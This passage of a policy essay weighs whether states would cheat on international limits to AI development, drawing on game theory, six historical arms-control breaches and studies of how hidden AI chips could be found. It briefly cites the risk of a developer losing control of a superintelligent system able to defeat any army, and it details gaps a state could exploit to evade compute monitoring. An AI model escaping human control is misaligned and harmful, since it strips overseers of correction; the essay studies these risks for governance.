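All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate when it discovers the breach. If the cheater has by then gained a permanent and decisive advantage, others can no longer punish it. Compliance then depends on whether others can respond within the breakout time, which is the time between the start of a breach and the cheater gaining the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent.

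A permanent prize also reverses the effect of patience. In the ordinary repeated game, a government that cares more about the future is more willing to comply, because it has more to lose from retaliation. If cheating could secure an advantage worth more than R in every later period, that concern makes cheating more attractive.

The cheater doesn't need to be confident of success. With R = 3, T = 5, P = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of three periods, the state should comply under the condition above. But if a breach might produce a permanent advantage worth 20 per period before the other side can react, and otherwise ends in an ordinary race, a 7% chance of that advantage is enough to make cheating the better choice.

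The threat to resume racing is also weaker if a race could end in human extinction, as some advocates of limits think. That would make P lower than S, a game Jervis calls Chicken. A player who expects the other to defect has to give way, because a total breakdown is worse than being exploited. A state that discovered a breach would then rather keep complying than race, and a cheater who knew this might not take the threat seriously. The more catastrophic a race would be, the more an agreement needs some other response to a breach.

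### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

If no punishment can follow a successful breach, a state will comply only if it prefers mutual restraint to winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rational government would have this preference about superintelligence. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

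They infer from these assumptions that a state trying to win faces three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The developer might lose control of a system capable of defeating any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in the country, which in the United States could end the liberal democracy that the project was meant to defend.

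The argument about control is the most original of the three. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require an extremely rapid jump in capability, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A rapid jump would also leave developers the least time to find methods of control that still worked on the new system. So if winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, it would also carry a greater risk of losing control of the system.

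Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it develops superintelligence alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other side develops it. With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is more than about 11%. They therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to enforce the limits.

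That threshold is so low mainly because being cheated is only one unit worse than racing. Yet Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If S were −80 instead of 0, the threshold would be 91%. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Since they count loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, the United States goes ahead. Restraint would be the better choice only if the United States were similarly confident, more than 90% sure that China would hold back.

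They could answer that a race would be nearly as disastrous as being cheated, which would bring P close to S and lower the threshold again. Much of the case for restraint therefore depends on how a government compares a race it might win with a defeat it would not foresee.

The claim that R is higher than T is also open to question. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government that thinks its engineers can manage the danger will value winning more highly. A one-party state may not mind a further concentration of power at home. They also assume that states seek security rather than dominance, but Trump's wish to preserve American leadership casts doubt on this.

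The danger of war depends on whether rivals can see a state's superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think such a project would be almost impossible to hide, since it would need enormous data centres. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. A state that could hide its project would run less risk of a pre-emptive attack, so secrecy would make cheating more attractive as well as harder to detect.

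### Not knowing the rival's game

A government that prefers mutual restraint to winning, as in a stag hunt, still cannot observe whether its rival does too. Suppose it is 70% sure that the rival does. There is then a 30% chance that the rival prefers winning and would cheat on any agreement where a single breach could decide the outcome. The government's confidence in compliance therefore cannot exceed 70%, and it will be lower if the rival might also cheat out of fear. Confidence of 70% is more than enough if the threshold is 11%, but far too low if it is 91%.

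Realists disagree about whether governments can reduce this uncertainty. In *Realists as Idealists*, a review of a book by Charles Glaser, Mearsheimer (2011) denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. Glaser is a realist who thinks that rational states should usually favour cooperation. Mearsheimer also makes an objection that doesn't depend on his doubts about signalling. Glaser's advice assumes a rational adversary, but Glaser also believes that great powers have often behaved recklessly. The first state to follow his advice would therefore be surrounded by others that might not follow it.

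Mearsheimer concludes that such a state would often do better to become as powerful as it can, and that it should even consider preventive war against a rising power. This is a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that two states could establish trust simply by showing each other that they were reliably rational. But Mearsheimer admits that reckless rivals would probably feel more threatened by this strategy and respond more aggressively.

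Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95) that cooperation can be a form of self-help, the realist term for a state's efforts to protect itself when nobody else will. Glaser (2003) restates the position in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, saying that a rational state should consider every means of becoming secure. It can build up its forces, restrain them to avoid frightening others, or create institutions that make cooperation safer. He claims that states build institutions when these are the best means available, not that institutions have power of their own. A state that fails to build them in those circumstances makes itself less secure.

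Glaser argues that the uncertainty realists cite against agreements is also part of what makes unrestrained competition dangerous. If rational states that wanted only security were certain of each other's motives, they would never end up in arms races or wars with each other. Refusing a limit protects a state from being cheated, but if the state then races ahead, it may convince a cautious rival that it seeks dominance, leading the rival to race too and become the threat that the state feared.

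Glaser also thinks that states can learn about each other's motives from their behaviour, and that institutions help them signal benign motives. In an AI agreement, a government that admitted inspectors to its data centres would be giving up the secrecy that a government planning to cheat would want to keep. A rival can learn from such gestures only if it could recover from misjudging the first few, so they are most useful early, before either side is close to a capability that could decide the contest.

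## What states gained by cheating on past arms agreements

Historians, inspectors and intelligence agencies have documented six breaches of past arms agreements well enough to show what the cheater hid, how long others took to find out, what the cheater gained and how the others responded. Germany committed one between the world wars, the Soviet Union committed two, and Iraq, North Korea and Russia committed one each. The objection to AI limits assumes that a cheater would usually hide its work for a long time, gain a great deal, and reveal the result too late for anyone to respond. None of the six breaches followed that course completely, though Iraq's might have if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

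### German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, capped the German army at 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time. According to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), they carried out 33,381 inspections before they left in early 1927. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. A later five-month general inspection found that Germany had complied with the terms in 95% of cases.

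The German army hid what weapons it could. In February 1927, about a month after the inspections ended, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army had some 350,000 illegal rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. But it had only enough ammunition for one day of battle, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968). Germany did its more ambitious work abroad, out of the inspectors' reach. Germans worked on tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union, and in 1922 the arms maker Krupp set up a Dutch front company so that its engineers could keep designing submarines.

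Other governments soon knew about much of this. In June 1925 the inspectors publicly accused Germany of hiding weapons and giving young people military training, as the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported. In late 1926 German Social Democrats told the Manchester Guardian that the army had made warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them back to Germany. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors anyway. Tanner thinks the Allies had come to worry more about a German-Soviet alliance than about German violations. The Allies also kept important parts of the inspectors' findings secret until a Belgian senator had them published in 1933, according to *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper report from that November.

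Germany gained little military strength from its cheating before Hitler came to power. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft, and in March 1933 it had enough ammunition to fight Poland for two weeks. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the Allies had largely succeeded in disarming Germany. But the secret design work did save time later. German engineers had designed 250-ton submarines in the Netherlands and built them in Finland, and these became the prototypes for the U-1 to U-24. Tanner considers this kind of research a more serious breach than the illegal training of troops, though he thinks it debatable how much the cheating of the 1920s contributed to German strength in the late 1930s.

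The large increase came after 1933. The German army grew from about 100,000 men to about 240,000 by the autumn of 1934, and aircraft production rose from 30 a month in 1933 to 425 a month in 1936. Hitler did not announce that he was rearming until March 1935, but the French general staff had already estimated the army at 140,000 men in October 1933, and later evidence suggests this was about right.

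France wanted to act on German rearmament, and in August 1933 it sent Britain a dossier on the subject and asked for comments. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of it. But the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, put off replying for months because he feared wrecking a disarmament conference in Geneva. He also argued that the evidence came from secret sources and that Britain could not produce it in public. In January 1934 the British government warned that if France went to the League of Nations, the result would be "a direct conflict between our two countries". France apparently dropped the matter.

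Burns and Urquidi present this as a failure of enforcement rather than verification. The strategist Fred Iklé had already raised the same problem in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* French intelligence also made enforcement less likely by exaggerating the German threat. It counted members of Nazi paramilitary groups as trained soldiers, and in February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 of them. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland two years later, the French did not realise how much stronger than Germany they still were.

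### Two Soviet violations

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. At about the same time it began vastly expanding its own programme, using genetic engineering to make germs more lethal or resistant to antibiotics. The convention had no inspections. Britain had included verification in its draft, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013) on the history of the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a programme that included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that pretended to do civilian work.

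In 1979, an accident at a military laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which made the United States suspicious. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Moscow denied everything. Proof came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. The Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years, according to the University of Maryland presentation.

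When the United States and Britain protested in May 1990, they kept the protest private to avoid weakening the reforming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. One of the programme's managers, Kanatjan Alibekov, took a draft reply to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the violation and ordered the programme to end. American and British experts visited some of the sites, but Russia demanded access to American military laboratories overseas in return, and the visits stopped after 1994. The Russian defence ministry has never opened its biological institutes to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin the government went back to denying that the programme had existed.

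The Soviet Union's large biological weapons programme gave it little that it could use in peacetime. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) points out that by keeping the weapons secret, the Soviet government gave up any chance of deterring anyone with them. The weapons it stockpiled all used natural germs rather than engineered ones. It had cluster bombs, and spray tanks for about 20 medium-range bombers, but it never completed a missile that could carry germs to America. Historians still do not know whom it meant to attack, though former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that China was a likely target. The weapons could have killed a great many people, since a single bomber could have sprayed between 1,000 and 4,000 square kilometres. The programme did not change the balance of power, partly because the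 Soviet Union never fought the wars it was preparing for.

Some Soviet officials may have cheated because they feared that the United States was cheating. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons, though President Nixon had closed their programme in 1969. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception a horrendous mistake, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It may have made little difference, since the Soviet leadership's available papers never mention the hints. Zilinskas thinks leading biologists played an important part by exaggerating what the Americans could do. The biologists wanted funding for modern genetics, which the army could provide.

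The other Soviet violation was a 30-storey radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the superpowers gave up nationwide defences against nuclear missiles. They agreed to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide interceptors. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that an American satellite spotted the station in July 1983, after several years of construction but about four years before it was due to start operating.

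Moscow said that its Siberian radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's leadership, conceded that the radar contradicted the ABM treaty because its antenna faced inland. Its most likely use was to warn of an attack. A secret American report obtained by the Washington Times concluded that the radar would close the last gap in Soviet radar coverage against incoming missiles (*Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*).

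Some Americans expected much worse. In *Soviet SALT Cheating*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Hamm warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to break out of the ABM Treaty and advised the United States to abandon the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. The CIA, less alarmed, noted that the radar could feed information to a defence system but considered it "potentially quite vulnerable", as a 1986 New York Times headline put it.

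The radar never went into operation. The Soviet Union stopped work on it and let an American congressional team film its empty interiors (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). President Reagan's advisers disagreed over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed the declaration. In 1988 Moscow tried to gain something from its violation by offering to tear the radar down if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). It got no such promise, and by May 1990 workers were taking the station apart to clear the way for a new treaty on long-range weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

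The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that the radar had strengthened the argument for Reagan's missile defence programme. So the Soviet Union paid for a station it never used and gave the United States a reason to build the defences the treaty was meant to prevent. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, openly and with the required notice, to build missile defences.

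### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq and North Korea both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Saddam Hussein's government responded with a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. The programme relied mainly on enormous electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies were looking for more modern equipment. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site, at Tuwaitha, and found all the declared material in place. They had no routine access to other buildings on the site, where some of the secret work took place.

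The programme stayed largely hidden for about nine years, until Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries carrying away the magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The IAEA later found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-grade material. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also started a crash effort to make one bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, but the war began before it could finish.

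Iraq comes closest of the six cases to supporting the objection. It had the time and the money, and inspectors were finding no violations. Estimates of how much longer it needed to build a nuclear weapon range from a year or two to several years. Other states found out when they did because Saddam started a war, and inspectors can't rely on a war to expose cheating. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites, but only in states that accept it.

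Iraq's cheating also hurt it later, because its denials were no longer credible, even when they were true. Inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme after 1991, but the United States and Britain invaded in 2003, partly because they believed that Saddam Hussein had restarted it. American investigators concluded in 2004 that he had not.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. Their samples pointed to several operations over about three years. American intelligence estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The inspectors caught the lie within months of arriving, but they could not establish how much plutonium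 was missing because North Korea refused them access to two waste sites.

The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul, so it negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and left about 8,000 used fuel rods under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, which an international consortium would build.

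North Korea kept to the plutonium freeze for eight years, but by the late 1990s it was acquiring uranium enrichment equipment, some of it through the private network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment effort in October 2002, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003, extracted the plutonium from the fuel rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated its arsenal at about 50 warheads in January 2025.

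This changed the balance of power in East Asia, and critics of arms control often cite it. But other governments knew about the plutonium in those fuel rods, because inspectors had been watching it until North Korea threw them out. North Korea then took nearly four more years to carry out a test. Other governments had time to respond, but no way of stopping North Korea that they considered worth the risk. The broken agreement had also helped keep North Korea from ever finishing two larger reactors that, by American estimates, could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

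### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Sea- and air-launched missiles remained legal, and both countries could test them from fixed launchers on land. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had used this exception. Russia fired the 9M729, a cruise missile, over long distances from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

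American intelligence agencies think Russia began work on the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s. The United States raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, about two years before Russia is thought to have deployed the first missiles. Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, pointing to missile defence launchers in Romania that it said could also fire cruise missiles. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had several battalions equipped with the 9M729.

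The 9M729 missile added less to Russian power than its range suggests, since Russian ships and aircraft already carried missiles that could reach many of the same targets. But its launchers are cheaper than ships and easy to move. According to Ukraine's foreign minister, Russia fired 9M729s at Ukraine more than 20 times between August and October 2025.

After protesting for more than five years, the United States left the treaty in August 2019. It tested a land-based cruise missile later that month, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. It could move quickly because it adapted missiles its navy already had. The United States left partly because of Russia, but also because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned kind.

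### How the cases compare

Detection time runs from the start of a breach until another party is confident enough of it to act. The times in the table are approximate because governments usually suspected a breach before they were sure of it.

| Case | What the cheater hid | Detection time | What it gained | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–36 | Weapons, training and design work, then a growing army | Months to a few years | Useful designs before 1933, a much stronger army afterwards | Protested, then tolerated it |
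| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | About 50 laboratories and factories | About 17 years | Weapons with no clear purpose and no deterrent value | Protested privately, visited some sites |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The purpose of a huge building | Several years, but before it could operate | Nothing | Made its removal a condition of a new treaty |
| Iraq, 1981–91 | Uranium enrichment | About 9 years | A few grams of weapons-grade material | Dismantled the programme after a war |
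| North Korea, 1989–2002 | Some plutonium, then uranium enrichment | About 3 years for plutonium, several for uranium | A head start on an arsenal it built after leaving the NPT | Negotiated, then imposed sanctions |
| 9M729 missile | The missile's range | Roughly 5 to 10 years | A mobile version of an existing capability | Left the treaty and built similar missiles |

The two cheaters that changed the balance of power, Germany and North Korea, made their largest gains after others had discovered their cheating. Britain and France could have stopped Germany in 1933 but could not agree to try. North Korea could threaten Seoul, so attacking it was dangerous even before it had a bomb. Better detection would have helped little in either case. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for far longer but gained far less, partly because both superpowers already had enough nuclear weapons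 to destroy each other, and a secret addition to an arsenal of that size could not disarm the other side.

Cheaters also tended to work where inspectors could not go. Germany moved its forbidden work abroad, and Iraq used undeclared buildings. North Korea left its monitored plutonium alone and turned to uranium. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and Russia's 9M729 missile programme began within a few years. This suggests that inspection restrains cheaters where it applies, and that they look for gaps in it. If an AI agreement monitored only large data centres, the obvious gaps would be small sites, data centres in other countries and research on better methods.

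These six cases don't rule out the breach that worries opponents of AI limits, in which a cheater reaches a decisive capability before anyone else can react. All six cheaters were making weapons that took years to develop, and their rivals already had equivalents or could survive without them. An opponent could fairly reply that AI might develop faster than those weapons did and matter more.

### Whether democracies keep treaties while rivals cheat

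Dodge and Hochberg argue that treaties bind the United States more tightly than its rivals because American courts and agencies enforce them. They write that during the Cold War, American institutions made cheating impossible while an agreement was in force. They add that a state that cheats learns more about a banned weapon than one that obeys the ban. The history of biological weapons supports both claims. The United States had destroyed its stocks by the early 1970s and converted its main laboratory to cancer research, while the Soviet Union spent two decades learning how to engineer germs.

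Most of the six breaches also came from dictatorships or authoritarian governments. But Germany was a democracy until 1933, and Burns and Urquidi find that its civilian leaders actively or passively approved of the armed forces' violations. Democracy didn't prevent the cheating, but it seems to have made it harder to carry out and hide. The historian Berenice Carroll, whom Burns and Urquidi cite, notes that the treaty's restrictions had become part of German law, that many Germans favoured disarmament, and that the risks put off people who might have helped the army. Large chemical companies refused to help the army develop gas weapons, apparently because they feared for their foreign business. A German political party gave the story to the Manchester Guardian.

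The United States also kept its commitments less well than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. It was often late delivering the fuel oil it had promised North Korea, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and the two power reactors were years behind schedule when the agreement collapsed. These failures were public and much less serious than a secret enrichment programme, but they gave North Korea some reason to doubt that the United States would keep its side of the deal. Scientists in a democracy can also breach an agreement without their government's knowledge. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that researchers at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, and said that the government had not known.

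Authoritarian governments have kept agreements that required large sacrifices. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991, more than twice as many as the United States, while each country's inspectors monitored the other. During the same years, it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention and lying about it. The leaders and political system were the same in both cases, so the type of government cannot explain the difference. Inspection probably explains part of it. Gorbachev also wanted the INF Treaty, whereas his military kept the biological programme going despite orders to wind down parts of it.

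Russia and the United States both met the limits of the 2010 New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons by the 2018 deadline. Russia openly stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and openly suspended its participation the next year. Japan also left the Washington Naval Treaty openly, giving two years' notice in 1934. The end of that treaty, which Aschenbrenner uses as an example of a limit that could not hold, mainly shows that a state may decide a limit no longer suits it. That is a different danger from secret cheating and gives other states more warning.

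More than 180 states have promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's governing board has found only six in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six had authoritarian governments at the time, so Dodge and Hochberg are right about who is most likely to cheat. But many authoritarian members have never been found in breach, and a government that expected all of them to cheat would have been wrong most of the time.

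A treaty can also be useful after a member breaks it. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that the ban on biological weapons probably reduced their role in world affairs despite the Soviet violation. Governments rarely claim to have such weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. He acknowledges that nobody can be certain what states would have built without the ban.

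### Cheating that the record leaves out

Historians can only count the cheating that someone discovered, and some probably went undiscovered. In two of the six cases, discovery depended heavily on luck. Western governments might have gone on underestimating the Soviet programme by a factor of ten if Pasechnik had not defected, and the IAEA might have gone on reporting that Iraq's declared material was in order if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

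South Africa shows how much a state can hide. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, and disclosed them only in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a programme but did not know how far it had gone. South Africa did not violate the treaty, because it built the weapons before it joined, but a member might have built them in secret too and never disclosed them.

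Any breach that has stayed hidden for decades, however, probably did not change the balance of power very much. A state has to reveal what it has in order to coerce or deter others, and using a secret weapon in war usually gives it away. But a government could gain a good deal from an undetected breach of an AI agreement, because it could use a secret AI system to speed up research, break into foreign computers or make money without revealing that the system existed.

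Governments have also made false accusations of cheating. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using biological weapons, but Soviet documents from 1953 show that the charges were fraudulent, according to the University of Maryland presentation. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons for use in Southeast Asia, but according to the presentation, the Soviet programme never produced any. These cases and the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest that governments may perceive breaches that did not happen, as well as miss real ones.

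The record of agreements that states kept is also misleading, because governments tend to sign agreements they expect to keep or that require little of them. Trager notes that biological and chemical weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries considered them less effective than their other weapons. In general, he writes, arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. States may never reach the agreements they would be most tempted to break. For example, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a full ban on nuclear tests, so nobody knows whether either side would have cheated on one.

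Of the six, only Versailles was forced on the state that cheated, and Germany began to violate it almost at once. An AI agreement would be voluntary, which should make compliance more likely. But the leading states would have to give up something they value far more than most governments valued biological weapons, so the high rate of compliance with past treaties probably makes such an agreement look safer than it would be.

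## Whether a large training effort can be hidden

To train a powerful AI system in secret, a state would need chips unknown to the other parties to the agreement, and enough time to run them. The first premise of the objection therefore depends on how many chips a state could hide and how much training it could do with them before anyone noticed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides enforcement of a compute threshold into three tasks: preventing misuse of known chips, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding chips that a state has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, assessed whether each task would remain feasible as the number of chips needed for a breach fell, which will happen if algorithmic progress continues. They concluded that the first two would remain feasible and that the search for hidden chips would fail first. They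 considered only technical feasibility, so a regime that meets their standard could still be too costly or intrusive for states to accept.

### Chips that inspectors know about

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every known AI chip sits in a monitored building. Cameras and inspectors watch the hardware, sensors record its power use and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still cannot tell what some of the chips are doing, they can have the operator switch those chips off or, in the worst case, shut down the whole site. Shutting down hardware to settle a doubt is expensive, but it works as well for a small group of chips as for a large one. A lower threshold therefore makes monitoring known chips more expensive, but not impossible.

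Less restrictive methods would let the chips keep running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier for recognising AI training from hardware measurements. Such a tool helps only with machines that someone already monitors.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at a handful of factories and follow each one through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track.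 China has a growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. For now, a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex for a state to build in secret.

Once chips are on a register, inspectors don't have to see all of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Suppose that a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors ask to see n chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

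1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips, this is 95%. The check works only if the state cannot pass one chip off as another, so Baker and colleagues also suggest giving each chip a hard-to-forge identifier.

Security features in chips could also help inspectors verify where the chips are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal in which a server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. If many chips stopped replying at once, inspectors would know something was wrong. The method works only if the chip's owner cannot defeat the security features, and Baker and colleagues say such features have a mixed record at best. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those on leading companies' chips.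 Fixing such a flaw could require replacing millions of chips.

More fundamentally, inspectors cannot pick a chip for a random check or send it a timed challenge if it was never on the register.

### Chips that nobody has declared

A state can prove that it has a data centre by showing it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have another. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq in the 1980s.

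Inspectors can put an upper limit on the number of AI chips anyone could be hiding by subtracting the chips they have accounted for from the world total. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

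Most of those million chips are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has surveyed, but a treaty has to allow for some being elsewhere. An audit that accounted for 99% of the world's chips would still miss about 200,000, and that number will rise as manufacturers sell more. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large ones and worked from public sources. Governments that had signed a treaty could demand sales records and should be able to locate considerably more.

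A state that had collected enough chips would still have to house them. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. They fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings, and satellite images show this mismatch. The cooling equipment for a tenth as many chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that.

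The evidence for this figure is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from a single analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for data centres. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below. But the sample contained only four of the smaller sites, and the largest drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

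The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be hard to conceal. Heat gives a site away, so the power its chips use matters more than their number. As chips become more efficient, a 10-megawatt site will be able to do more computing.

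Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check individually. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power around the clock, so the records would only produce a list of possible sites. With the threshold lowered to 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use comparable amounts of power. The records may also be unreliable, because the utility that supplies them may answer to the government under suspicion.

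Nobody knows how many chips would escape a serious treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted one, and a member of its technical governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape. The top of that range would fill five of the largest hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible. Chips wear out, so the hidden stock would shrink over the years if inspectors kept new chips from being added.

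### What hidden chips could compute

At 40% of its full speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the time a run takes is

time in seconds = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

Ten thousand chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, they would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and reach 10^27 FLOP in 250 million seconds, or about eight years.

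Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements, four of which would ban training above a specific compute threshold. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, another proposal sets it at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
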